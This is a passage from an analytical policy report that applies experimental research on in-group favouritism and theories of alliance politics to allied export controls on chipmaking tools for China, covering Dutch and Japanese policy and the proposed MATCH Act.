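Weisel and Böhm repeated the experiment with 1,550 students at three German universities, grouping them by the party they supported. The four mainstream parties were the Christian Democrats and Free Democrats on one side of German politics, and the Social Democrats and Greens on the other. Some students instead faced supporters of the National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party that supporters of all four mainstream parties saw as morally different from themselves.

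Among the mainstream parties, the results resembled those for football. Students contributed more often in the two games that let them help their own group without harming the other (68 percent) than in the IPD (36 percent). Stronger enmity made students more likely to withhold help, but had no significant effect on how often they did harm.

NPD supporters were the exception. Of the students who contributed in the IPD-MD when facing them, about half chose to harm them. In the version with help, 85 percent of the contributors gave them nothing. Some of these students may have been unwilling to give money to people whose cause they opposed, which is a little different from wanting to harm them. That explains the use of the harmful pool less well, because students could have helped their teammates just as much without harming the NPD supporters.

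The party experiment also bears on whether a worse enemy makes a group more cooperative. Weisel and Böhm's estimates imply that in the IPD roughly a quarter of students contributed against supporters of their own party, and roughly half against the NPD. In the other two games combined, about 71 percent contributed against supporters of their own party and about 62 percent against the NPD. So students contributed more against a rival they found morally offensive only when contributing meant hurting that rival, and not when they could help their teammates without doing so.

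The football fans were also not significantly more willing to contribute against a historic rival than against fellow supporters of their own club. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a more intense rivalry automatically brings a group closer together. But each person made only one decision, so the experiments can't show the effects of a long rivalry.

### Why harming and not helping differ

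Losing €20 and missing out on €20 are similar for the person affected, but the people deciding might not treat them alike. Weisel and Böhm offer several reasons for this, including that people tend to judge a harmful act more severely than a failure to act, even if the consequences are the same. Somebody who gives only to friends can feel that he has done nothing to a rival, which is harder to feel after taking the rival's money.

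Another possible reason is concern for status. Earlier work on these games found that people who harm the other group lose prestige but appear more dominant, whereas people who help it lose prestige and also appear less dominant. A Dortmund fan who gives money to Schalke supporters may worry about what other Dortmund fans would think. But the decisions in this experiment were anonymous, so concern for reputation could have influenced them only through habit.

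Weisel and Böhm also suggest that the pattern may be partly Western. Most experiments that found more discrimination in giving than in harming took place in Western countries, where people may think more about gaining good things than about avoiding bad ones. If so, the result may not hold for officials in Beijing.

They suggest that describing a refusal to help as harm might make people less willing to refuse, though they did not test this. In trade, the two sides often describe the same refusal differently. A country that stops selling a machine may think it is merely no longer helping, while the customer who had planned a factory around the machine sees it as an attack.

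### How strong the favouritism is

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combines the results of many experiments on how people treat members of their own and other groups. People cooperated more with their own group, by an average of 0.32 standard deviations (*d* = 0.32). The standard deviation measures how much individuals vary.

An effect of 0.32 is fairly small, and many people treat outsiders better than others treat members of their own group. If cooperation follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person dealing with a member of their own group will be more cooperative than a randomly chosen person dealing with an outsider about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if people favoured neither group.

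The effect was larger in social dilemmas, where each person's earnings depend on what the other does (0.42), than in games such as the dictator game, where one person divides some money and the other has to accept the result (0.19). It was also stronger when both people knew which group the other belonged to than when only one did.

These results suggest that favouritism comes partly from expectations. People may help members of their own group because they expect help in return, but the recipient in a dictator game cannot return it. Favouritism was also weaker when players moved in turn than when they moved simultaneously, probably because the second player can respond to what the first did and needs to rely less on the group label.

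Balliet and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from favouring the in-group rather than treating outsiders especially badly. Romano, Balliet and colleagues (2017) reached a similar view in *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies*, which covered a much wider range of countries than the German experiments. They also found that people in all these societies cooperated more, with both insiders and outsiders, when their reputation was at stake.

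Some evidence points the other way. In a column carried by Naked Capitalism (2019), researchers report that groups deciding after discussion were less likely to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma than individuals deciding alone, and behaved more antisocially overall. One of the games let players halve somebody else's payoff at a cost to themselves, which a purely selfish person would never do. Cabinets and ministries make decisions in groups, so results from individuals choosing alone may make governments look kinder than they are.

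### Playing a shared game first

In the experiments described so far, the two groups met only as opponents. In *Prior interaction, identity, and cooperation in the Inter-group Prisoner's Dilemma*, Cason, Lau and Mui (2019) had members of both groups play a coordination game together before one round of the IPD. In a coordination game, people do well by making choices that fit together. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe only if both keep left or both keep right.

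The rate of cooperation in the IPD rose from 8 percent without the shared game to 42 percent with it. Cason and colleagues link cooperation to concern for the other group, which implies that they mean cooperation between the groups, so the rise is a sign of less conflict. In Bornstein's experiments, cooperation meant contributing to one's own team, so a similar rise in his IPD would have been a sign of more conflict.

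An undated abstract from the same project, for Cason, Lau and Mui's *Identity, Bounded Rationality, and Coordination in the Inter-Group Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives the cooperation rate by team, with 8.3 percent of teams cooperating without any earlier contact. It also explains why a modest change in feeling could have a large effect. Each team always earns more money by defecting, but if the teams care enough about each other, cooperating becomes the better choice for each as long as the other cooperates too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. The game can settle into cooperation or conflict, depending largely on what each side expects of the other.

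A survey after the experiment and an analysis of the players' chat messages both indicated that succeeding at a shared game had made people care more about the other group. However, two groups that try to coordinate and fail may think worse of each other afterward.

In the undated abstract, Cason and colleagues also report that letting the groups talk to each other before the IPD, in addition to playing the shared game, raised cooperation by 700 percent over the baseline, which would be about two-thirds of teams. They left this figure out of the 2019 abstract, so it deserves less weight than the rise to 42 percent. Still, it contrasts with the effect of talk in Goren and Bornstein's experiment, where players could speak only to their own teammates.

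### What follows for talks between rivals

If governments behaved like the people in these experiments, they would probably withhold help from a rival more readily than they would harm it. A government might keep a useful safety technique to itself even if it would lose nothing by sharing it. Active harm is less certain, because it was rare in the laboratory, more common among football fans, and most common when people thought the other group was immoral. Governments that describe their rivalry as a contest between right and wrong would be closer to that last case than governments that only compete for markets.

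But refusing a favour is different from refusing a deal. A Dortmund fan who gave nothing to Schalke supporters lost nothing, since helping them would have brought nothing in return. In talks on preventing accidents with AI, each side may get something it wants, such as a warning that lets it protect its own people, so a government that walks away may lose that benefit too. The football experiment measures how many people will deny a rival something when they lose nothing by it, not how many would do so at a loss to themselves.

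Governments that can both gain from talking are more like Cason's teams, who had a problem to solve together before they had a reason to fight. But real rivals would usually have to start the shared task in the middle of the contest, and neither Halevy's experiments nor Weisel and Böhm's included a shared task. Rivals may also doubt each other's promises, or fear that what they disclose will help the other side catch up. Talks could easily fail for those reasons, but a preference for one's own group does not by itself mean that they will.

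## What the experiments predict for states, and what other theories predict

To check the experiments against the record, we have to decide what stands for a player, a contribution and so on when the groups are blocs of governments and companies. One reasonable matching is this:

| Element | In the experiments | In the US-led bloc | In China's bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player | One person, usually anonymous | A national government | A company or provincial government |
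| Contribution | Money given to the group's project | Refusing sales to China, or paying into joint projects | Sharing know-how, or buying Chinese chips when foreign ones are better |
| Free-riding | Keeping the money | Selling what another ally's companies have to refuse | Buying foreign chips while others make do with Chinese ones |
| Prize | Extra money for the winning group | A lead over China in AI, and the safety it may bring | Chips that no foreign government can cut off |
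| Punishment | In some games, fines that players pay to impose on free-riders | US fines, or the loss of US technology | Loss of state funding, or of a manager's job |
| Communication | A few minutes' talk with teammates | Diplomacy and shared intelligence | Meetings with ministries and Party officials |

An export control resembles the harmful pool in the IPD-MD because it helps the allies only by holding China back. A joint research project is closer to the harmless pool, since it can help them without taking anything from China. Players in the laboratory mostly chose the harmless pool. If governments behave like these players, allies should take part in joint research more readily than in export controls, at least when the two cost about the same.

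### Where the comparison breaks down

A government is a group, and groups tend to cooperate with each other less than individuals do. *Group formation and the evolution of human social organization* (De Dreu, Gross and Romano, 2023) suggests two reasons. Whatever a member gives to outsiders is no longer available to the group, and the rules that protect people from cheats usually apply only within the group. No court can make the US or China keep a promise about AI the way a Dutch court can enforce a contract between two Dutch firms.

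Large groups also contain smaller ones, whose members may put each other first. For a Dutch minister, the in-group might be the US-led bloc, the European Union, the Netherlands or the town where ASML has its factory. If she lets ASML sell to China, she is free-riding on the allies but cooperating parochially with the Dutch. Parochial cooperation could explain either decision afterwards, so we need to choose the group beforehand. We use the whole bloc, including members that resist US policy, because if we counted only the countries that comply, the prediction that allies cooperate could never fail.

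In most of the experiments, the researchers put people into groups they could not leave, whereas allies can keep ties with the rival bloc. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, describes Asian allies that are strengthening their defence ties with the United States and would like to depend less on the Chinese market, but are unable or unwilling to give it up.

Most experimenters also gave every player the same money and the same powers. The United States is far stronger than any of its allies, and it writes many of the rules they have to follow and imposes the penalties, much as an experimenter would.

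Companies that lose sales to export controls share the safety gains with others in their country, so they have good reason to lobby against controls that their government might otherwise accept. A parliament may also have to change the law before the government can impose controls. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* surveys the export control policies of the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, among others, because an ally can match US controls only if it has the legal power to do so. A willing government without that power could look like a free-rider for some time.

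Finally, players usually know what a contribution will bring, whereas nobody knows how much a given export control will slow Chinese AI. In *Unpredictable Futures, Parochial Pro-Sociality, and Intergroup Conflict*, Reddmann, Gross and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such uncertainty on 168 people in groups of three. In each round, a player had 30 units to keep, put into a group fund or spend on a contest in which one group attacked and another defended. In one condition, the fund always returned 1.5 times what the players had put in. In the other, it returned 0.5 or 2.5 times that amount at random, so the average was the same.

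Attackers whose fund was unpredictable contributed about four units less to it per round and spent about 1.4 units more on attacking. Even with a rival, they cooperated less when they could not be sure that cooperation would benefit them. Allies may similarly hesitate over controls that have unclear benefits or that Washington may soon relax, however worried they are about China.

### A rule for an ally's decision

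The rule that follows is this report's own device and comes from none of the theories discussed below. An ally restricts a sale when

*g* × *v* + *s* > *c*

Here *v* is the security gain that the restriction brings the whole group, *g* is the weight the ally puts on that gain, *s* is the penalty it avoids by complying with the United States, and *c* is its lost sales.

Suppose withholding a certain machine from China is worth €10 billion to the bloc and costs the ally €3 billion in sales. If the ally weights the bloc's gain at one-fifth, it values the restriction at €2 billion and keeps selling. If the rivalry raises that weight to two-fifths, the value rises to €4 billion and the ally stops. A threatened penalty of €2 billion would also make it stop, even if the weight stayed at one-fifth.

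Parochial cooperation is the claim that rivalry raises *g*, whereas coercion works through *s*. In both cases, an ally restricts sales while Washington's threat stands. If Washington withdraws the threat, an ally motivated by parochial cooperation will keep restricting sales, while a coerced ally will start selling again.

Even an ally that cares only about itself has a *g* above zero, because it receives some of the group's gain. In Weisel and Zultan's game, a contribution cost 50 units and brought the team 90, of which the contributor got a third, so a selfish player had a *g* of one-third. Since there was no penalty, a player needed a *g* above about 0.56 to contribute. The experiment tested whether a rival team would raise *g* that far.

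We can rarely observe *g* separately from *v* in governments. A minister who learns that a Chinese weapons programme uses a particular machine may stop sales of that machine because *v* has risen, without caring more about the allies. From outside, this would look exactly like parochial cooperation. *v* also depends on what other states do, since a Dutch restriction achieves little if Japan sells the same machine.

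*c* has to be defined a little more broadly, to include retaliation as well as lost sales. HCSS, a Dutch think tank, reports that fear of Chinese retaliation made South Korea reluctant to join the "Chips 4 Alliance", a group the United States had proposed with Japan and Taiwan. By one estimate that HCSS cites, Samsung earned 25 percent of its chip revenue in China and SK Hynix 40 percent. A government in that position could value the alliance highly and still refuse to join.

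### Leaving the cost to the largest ally

In the 1960s many Americans complained that the United States was paying too much of the cost of NATO. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) showed that this could happen even if every member acted sensibly in its own interest. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose that on its own Big Atlantis would buy ten units of defence and Little Atlantis four. As allies, each benefits from whatever the other buys, so once Big Atlantis has ten units, Little Atlantis already has more than the four it wanted and buys none.

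The result is less extreme if Little Atlantis spends some of the money it has saved on more defence, but Big Atlantis still pays a larger share of the cost than it gets of the benefits. Together they also buy too little defence, because each stops when another unit would cost more than it is worth to that country, ignoring its value to the other.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested this by ranking 14 NATO members by national income in 1964 and by the share of that income they spent on defence. The two rankings had a statistically significant correlation of 0.49, where 1 would mean an identical order. The United States spent 9.0 percent, the Netherlands 4.9 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent.

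Portugal was the main exception, with the second-smallest economy but the second-highest share, at 7.7 percent, probably in part because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to about 0.73. A country that has its own uses for an army will pay for more of it, which led Olson and Zeckhauser to the odd conclusion that allies who distrust one another may contribute more. Similarly, a government might restrict exports of chip technology partly to protect its own companies from Chinese competitors, and would then need less concern for the bloc to do so.

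The theory suggests that small allies should let the United States bear most of the cost of controlling chip exports. They also have a bargaining advantage, because a large ally values the common defence more and so loses more by withholding its contribution. And it can't easily threaten to leave a small one undefended, since conquering that ally would make the enemy stronger.

Export controls differ from armies in two ways, however. First, American soldiers can partly replace Dutch ones, but only ASML makes some of the lithography machines that the controls cover. If the Netherlands refused to restrict them, it could defeat the purpose of the controls rather than just leave Washington with more of the burden. Second, although the United States cannot exclude the Netherlands from whatever safety the controls provide, it can threaten to cut Dutch companies off from American technology, and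 Big Atlantis had no such threat.

Olson and Zeckhauser make an exception for all-out war and times of unusual insecurity, when countries may want so much defence that they do not cut back if an ally provides more. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as the United States mobilised. If small allies stepped up their controls during a very severe AI rivalry, this exception might explain it just as well as parochial cooperation would.

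### Fear of being left alone or dragged in

Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) explains allies' behaviour by two fears. A state that gives its ally too little support risks abandonment, where the ally fails to honour its commitments, while a state that gives too much risks entrapment, where the ally drags it into a conflict it would rather avoid. Snyder was writing about wars, and the nearest equivalent to entrapment in the chip trade is suffering Chinese retaliation for a policy that Washington chose.

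The ally that needs the other more is the one that gives way. Before the First World War, France strengthened its alliance with Russia by committing more itself, but strengthened its ties with Britain by getting a firmer British commitment. Snyder attributes this difference to France having more bargaining power over Britain than over Russia. By the same reasoning, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, which are close to China and rely on American military support, should give way to Washington on chips more readily than the Netherlands.

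Fear of abandonment can make an ally cooperate only while it believes that cooperating will keep its protector committed. The Defense News opinion piece *NATO foreshock runs deep through the Netherlands to China* (2024) quotes Frans-Paul van der Putten of the Clingendael Institute, another Dutch think tank, as saying that a smaller US role in NATO would probably also reduce American leverage over technology transfers to China. So allies might tighten their controls when they have mild doubts about US protection, but stop making the effort if those doubts become serious.

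An ally may also restrict sales to China to impress Washington. The mathematical model of alliance formation in *Fighting to Be Friends* shows that a state can use its bargaining with third parties to reassure a protector that is unsure of its loyalties. The model concerns countries seeking an alliance, but an existing ally that fears abandonment has a similar reason to look tough on China.

Snyder thought these fears are weaker when two superpowers dominate the world, because neither the superpowers nor their allies have other partners to turn to. He saw this as a major reason why quarrels in NATO persisted. It also left the United States and the Soviet Union freer to make concessions to each other, because they did not have to fear losing their allies. By contrast, in the decade before 1914, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, realised that Britain's tightening ties with France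 and Russia were provoking Germany, but he feared losing both partners if he tried to reassure Germany.

If AI is now a contest between two dominant powers, Snyder's theory predicts persistent quarrels among allies, which we would not expect from parochial cooperation. It also predicts that the two rivals will find it easier to conciliate each other than the powers of 1914 did, because worries about allies will get in the way less, though Snyder did not think it would be easy. But his theory treats each state as a single rational actor and, as he says in a footnote, leaves out internal politics, so it cannot explain the influence of a company such as ASML or of a hostile parliament.

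### Control of the supply network

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and announced new sanctions, many of them on foreign companies that might have no presence in the United States. The French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, protested that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". Farrell and Newman (2019) open *Weaponized Interdependence* with this dispute and ask where such power comes from.

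Farrell and Newman argue that networks of trade, finance and communication tend to grow around a few hubs, because businesses gain by connecting where others already have. A state with authority over a hub can collect information about what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. It can also cut an opponent off from the hub, the chokepoint effect. Export licensing offers some of both, since applicants must tell the government who the buyer is before officials decide whether to allow the sale.

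A state also needs suitable laws and agencies. The United States and its allies had them for SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international transfers. They could monitor the service and exclude countries from it when they agreed. On the internet, the United States could gather information even when its allies objected, but it had no legal means of making American companies shut other countries out.

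When the hubs are in more than one country, the governments have to work together to use them. Chipmaking's hubs are spread across countries, but the foreign direct product rule gives Washington a way around the need for cooperation. That option raises *s* in the decision rule, and the increase should be largest for countries whose companies most need American technology.

However, Farrell and Newman think fear is only part of why European governments comply. They quote a French parliamentary report that attributes Europe's acceptance of US pressure to "shared democratic values and indeed economic interests" and warns the United States not to abuse it. An ally that values the relationship may therefore comply with a rule it did not help write, and still resent how Washington treats it.

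A state can also lose leverage by using it. After the United States excluded ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from global supply chains, the Chinese government appears to have seriously reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Farrell and Newman think change would come faster if US allies defected, because those allies control important hubs or could build alternatives. Small Wars Journal's *Economic War Comes of Age* (2026) summarises a similar warning from Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States needs to coordinate with its allies and could undermine its power by overusing its leverage.

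China can use leverage too. *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell and Newman's later essay in Foreign Affairs, warns that other powers now have chokepoints of their own. This could make talks between rivals more likely, since each can offer to stop hurting the other.

### Whether an outside enemy unites a group

Sociologists made a similar claim long before experimenters tested it with money. Early in the twentieth century, Georg Simmel argued in *The Sociology of Conflict* that a struggle changes each side's inner structure as well as the relations between them. *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel* explains that a group can allow its members considerable local autonomy in peacetime but must concentrate its energies and centralise its activities once a struggle begins.

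A group can become more centralised without its members becoming more willing to cooperate. If Beijing merges competing chip firms and tells provinces which projects to support, China's effort becomes more unified, as Simmel would expect, even if every manager involved dislikes the arrangement. The same is true of Washington's allies if decisions about exports move from trade ministries to prime ministers' offices. Nobody in the IPD could order a player to contribute, so the experiments provide evidence about willingness but very little about centralisation.

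In *The Functions of Social Conflict*, Lewis Coser (1956) later examined when conflict helps keep a group together. He thought that even conflict inside a group could help, by restoring unity where hostile feelings had threatened it. A public argument between the US and Dutch governments may therefore be how they settle a dispute that would do more damage if both kept quiet, so it doesn't prove that their alliance is weakening.

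*The Conflict–Cohesion Hypothesis* (2011) reviews research that links conflict between groups to emotional bonds among members, stereotyping, self-sacrifice and changes in how groups organise themselves. For states, the most familiar example is the rally effect, in which support for a country's leader rises at the start of an international crisis. The rise is often short-lived. It also occurs among citizens who already share a government, so it is only weak evidence that countries will give up sales to help one another.

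### When rivals cooperate

In De Dreu, Gross and Romano's theory, parochial cooperation doesn't rule out dealings with the other group. They expect groups that rarely meet to leave each other alone, and groups that meet often to compete if one side's gain is the other's loss. If their interests coincide, groups that meet often should cooperate with each other as they do among themselves, and may eventually merge.

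The United States and China deal with each other often and have some shared and some opposed interests. De Dreu and colleagues expect cooperation to remain parochial between groups in this position, but they also expect the groups to negotiate explicitly over what each gives and gets, which implies hard bargaining rather than silence. A deal that clearly benefits both countries would be consistent with the theory, but an unreciprocated favour would contradict it.

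Talks can also succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to group feeling. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) starts from the problem that measures making one state safer tend to make others less safe. He argues that states are more likely to cooperate when being cheated would do them little harm, when they have much to gain from working together and when each expects the other to cooperate. It also helps if they can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

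On this reasoning, the two governments could agree to warn each other about AI accidents more easily than to limit the training of powerful models. The United States would be little worse off than without an agreement if China failed to give a warning, but China might gain a decisive lead if it secretly broke a limit on training. Some safety research is also hard to discuss because methods that make a model more reliable can make it more useful to an army.

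### What each theory leads us to expect

| Theory | When allies tighten controls | How willing they are | Who bears the cost | US–China safety talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial cooperation | As relations with China worsen, even without new US threats | They keep the controls when US pressure eases | Allies accept losses beyond what their own safety justifies | Bargains that benefit both, but few favours |
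| Alliance free-riding | Late, or not at all if the US is doing enough | Low, except where controls also serve their own purposes | The United States bears more than its share | No clear prediction |
| Alliance dilemma | When they worry about losing US protection | Higher among allies that depend more on the US | The most dependent allies give up the most | Less hampered by allies if two powers dominate, though still difficult |
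| Network leverage | Soon after new US rules or threats | Low, with companies seeking suppliers beyond US reach | Companies that depend most on US technology | Deals to ease pressure, if each side can hurt the other |
| Conflict and cohesion | After serious clashes with China | Higher while members feel a common danger | Members make sacrifices, under more central control | Harder during a clash |

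These theories can all be partly true. A Japanese minister might worry about China, want to please Washington and know that Tokyo Electron needs American parts. We can still ask which consideration was decisive.

Many events fit all five theories. For example, each could explain why an ally tightened its controls a few months after a new US rule if China was also behaving more aggressively at the time. The theories are easier to tell apart when an ally's relations with China worsen but US pressure eases, or when relations improve but US pressure increases.

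### What would count against parochial cooperation

Before turning to the record, it is worth saying which findings would make parochial cooperation less believable:

- **Allies weaken their controls as the rivalry grows**, even though US pressure and their likely losses have not changed.
- **Allies restrict sales only under threat**, and resume them once the threat has gone, although China still worries them as much as before.
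- **Companies and governments exploit one another's restraint.** Allies sell what other allies have refused to sell, or Chinese firms buy foreign chips whenever they can while calling on others to buy Chinese.
- **Allies join export controls but neglect joint projects** that would help them at a similar cost. That would suggest that they want to hurt China or avoid a penalty, rather than to help one another.
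- **The United States and China help each other without asking for anything in return** while they are still competing hard, for example by sharing valuable safety methods.

The second finding would be the most damaging, because it would show that the results depended on *s*. A single refusal of a US request by an ally would be weaker evidence, since the ally might think the particular control useless or lack the legal power to impose it. A minister's complaints are also weaker evidence than what customs officials let through.

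Evidence in favour is harder to find. Böhm and Rockenbach could compare groups that saw a rival's contributions with otherwise similar groups that did not. There is only one US–China AI rivalry, and we can't observe what the same governments would have done without it. The rivalry has also grown alongside other things that might affect their decisions, including the military importance of AI.

An event that two theories both predict can do little to decide between them, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose coercion is the only alternative to parochial cooperation, and we start by thinking the two equally likely. If allies had an 80 percent chance of tightening controls under parochial cooperation and a 70 percent chance under coercion, seeing them do it would raise our confidence in parochial cooperation only from 50 to about 53 percent. Now suppose an ally kept its controls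 after Washington had dropped all its threats. If that had a 60 percent chance under parochial cooperation and a 10 percent chance under coercion, our confidence would rise from 50 to about 86 percent.

Even the second event would not be conclusive, because an ally might keep its controls for other reasons. It might have come to fear China for its own reasons, or its companies might have found other customers.

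Comparisons within the rivalry can partly make up for the missing control group. We can compare products that US rules cover with similar products they don't, allies that depend heavily on American technology with those that depend on it less, or the same ally before and after a policy change in Washington. These comparisons are imperfect because Washington chooses where to apply pressure, and it has most reason to do so where allies are least willing. Some allies may act without pressure because they needed none, and an ally under heavy pressure might have done some of the same things anyway.

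## Export controls on chipmaking tools: the United States, the Netherlands and Japan

Since 2019 the United States has repeatedly asked the Dutch and Japanese governments to help keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and each time both governments have had to decide how much business their companies should give up.

### From the first blocked machine to the controls of 2023

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China, and in 2019 it let the licence lapse. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), an article by the Dutch technology news site IO+, reports that the government stopped the sale at the last minute under heavy US pressure.

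Washington could ask the Dutch government to block the sale but apparently could not order it to, because the machine contained too little American technology to fall under US export law. The Dutch needed no new law to refuse, since they already controlled EUV machines under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries (now 42) that keep a common list of sensitive goods. No other company makes EUV machines, so no competitor could fill the order. ASML had no existing EUV sales in China, so it stood to lose only prospective ones.

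On 7 October 2022 the US government acted first and without its allies, barring American toolmakers without a licence from supplying or servicing Chinese factories that make advanced chips. It put similar limits on Americans working for foreign companies. ASML and Tokyo Electron could still sell most of their machines to China. Tokyo Electron had a chance to take orders that American companies lost, since it competes with Applied Materials and Lam Research in machines that deposit and etch the layers of a chip. ASML had no American competitor in advanced lithography to take orders from, but the other tools would have been of little use to a Chinese factory without ASML's machines.

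US officials then spent months asking the Dutch and Japanese governments to follow. They could threaten to apply the foreign direct product rule to foreign machines and assure each government that the other would act too. In January 2023 the three governments reached an unpublished understanding. Japan announced that year that it would restrict 23 types of chipmaking equipment, according to a Reuters report cited in *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs ‘backfire’*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Japanese rules took effect in July. The Dutch rules followed in September and covered ASML's better immersion machines, the NXT:2000i and its successors. Because both countries acted, Nikon, ASML's only rival in immersion lithography, could not simply take the orders that ASML had to refuse.

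Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government named China. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, told parliament the controls had three aims: to keep Dutch technology out of foreign weapons, to avoid long-term dependence on others and to preserve the country's technological lead. A government could pursue all three without caring much about its allies. These aims may also have been easier to defend in parliament than complying with a request from Washington.

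### The older immersion machines

In October 2023 the US government extended its controls to two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, bound for advanced chip factories in China. It claimed authority over such machines if they had any American content, unless the exporting country controlled them itself. ASML therefore needed a US licence to export them from the Netherlands to those factories until September 2024, when the Dutch trade minister, Reinette Klever, required a Dutch licence for both models instead.

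The Dutch control mainly changed who issued the licences. ASML said it expected no financial effect, even though the control looked like a further tightening. By adopting it, the Netherlands recovered the power to decide individual cases and could approve sales that Washington might have refused. A government that cared only about its own authority would have done the same, so this step is poor evidence that the rivalry had made the Dutch more willing to contribute.

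When the US government added rules on foreign-made tools in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan. This rewarded both countries for having their own controls and gave them a reason to keep those controls, since Washington could withdraw the exemption.

### What the allies still sell and service

ASML has continued to sell immersion machines to China because the controls require a licence rather than ban sales outright. IO+ reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are now thought to be running there. Chinese engineers can expose each wafer several times to print finer patterns than a single exposure allows. This costs more and ruins more chips, but Huawei gets its Ascend AI chips this way.

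The larger gap is in servicing. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not maintain machines in Chinese factories known to produce advanced chips. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron still may, even for machines they could no longer sell. So a Chinese factory choosing a new etching machine has a good reason to buy from Tokyo Electron, whose engineers can still service it. This form of backfilling is less visible than taking over a refused order, but the American company loses business either way.

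### Japan between Washington and Beijing

Japan has added to its controls since 2023. It announced further plans in April 2024 and, according to the Global Times, imposed controls on more than a dozen semiconductor-related items in April 2025. China is a large market for Japan's toolmakers. Tokyo Electron made half of its sales there in the spring of 2024, though the share had fallen to 27 percent by the first quarter of 2026. In the financial year ending in March 2026, Japan's five largest chip equipment makers together sold 1.47 trillion yen ($9.19 billion) of equipment to China, after the first decline on record.

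The Japanese business paper Nikkei Asia, from which the Global Times took the figures, attributed Japan's lost sales to Beijing's support for Chinese toolmakers. Losing customers to cheaper local suppliers is not a sacrifice for the allies' common effort. The high share in 2024 does not prove that Tokyo Electron had been backfilling either, because American toolmakers' sales to China also rose in that period. Much of the increase probably came from Chinese companies stockpiling machines before the next set of rules.

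A political quarrel between China and Japan provides a better test. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan, and the Chinese government responded with a series of measures. In June 2026 it put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watch list (Hsiao, 2026, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*). In September it began to demand cash deposits of up to 99.2 percent on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical used in making chips. China said Japanese companies had been selling the chemical too cheaply, but *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) describes the deposits as one of several measures against Japan since Takaichi's remark.

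Meanwhile, the US government had stopped pushing. ChinaTalk notes that it has not substantively updated its chip controls since December 2024, and that the Trump administration considered relaxing them. From November 2025 until Congress took up the matter in April 2026, Japan's relations with China were getting worse while US pressure was weak. Japan still had not stopped its companies from servicing advanced Chinese factories when ChinaTalk described the gap, after the bill in Congress had passed a House committee. If rivalry alone made allies more cooperative, we would expect Japan to have acted during those months.

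This is weak evidence against the idea that the rivalry tightens cooperation within each bloc. The quarrel also made any new restriction riskier for Japan, because Beijing had shown that it would punish Japanese companies, and it could have punished them much harder.

### What the MATCH Act would do

In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would give allies a deadline to match US controls and extend US controls to their companies if they missed it. The main texts are the original House bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, 2026), the Senate bill (U.S. Senate, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, 2026), and a replacement text offered in committee that April (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment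 in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026).

All three first have US officials draw up two lists, one of tools and one of factories. The tools are those that China and a few other countries, such as Russia and Iran, do not make in high volume and to the standard of the market leader. These tools could not go anywhere in China, even to factories that make only simple chips, except to factories that foreign companies already own. The original House bill named all DUV immersion machines, regardless of precision. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* gives ASML's NXT:2000i class and Nikon's NSR-S631E as examples of machines a ban would cover. The replacement text refers instead to entries on the US control list, which cover other kinds of equipment as well as lithography.

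The list of factories includes any plant in China that makes advanced chips, unless a foreign company already owned it when the Act passed. It also includes the plants of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and Chinese toolmakers. The restrictions on these factories cover any item that US law can reach, not just the tools on the first list.

Next, US diplomats would ask the Netherlands, Japan and any other supplier country to adopt equivalent controls. The texts differ on how long they would have and how strict the controls would be:

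| | Original House and Senate bills | House replacement text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Sales to listed factories | Licence needed, with a policy of refusing it | Licence needed, with a presumption of refusal |
| Servicing at listed factories | Licence needed, with a policy of refusing it | Licence needed |

Officials could grant the extra days only once, and only if allied governments were already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards their own controls. Under the Senate bill, US controls would extend to an ally only after officials certified that diplomacy had failed and that further delay would materially harm American security. Under the replacement text, US controls would extend by default to every supplier country that had not complied, unless officials certified that all of them had.

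The Act would claim broad authority over Dutch and Japanese machines. It would cover any foreign machine that is made with American technology, has any American content, or contains chips presumably designed or made with American tools, as almost all modern machines do. "Servicing" is just as broad and includes repairs, software updates, training and remote advice. Under the replacement text, a senior US official would write to the chief executives of the foreign toolmakers to describe the new rules and the penalties for breaking them.

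An ally could get the US controls lifted by adopting its own. If US officials later found that the ally had weakened its controls, they would have to restore the US controls within 60 days of that finding. The Act expires after five years in both House texts, so it would be less permanent than ChinaTalk suggests when it describes the controls as carved into stone.

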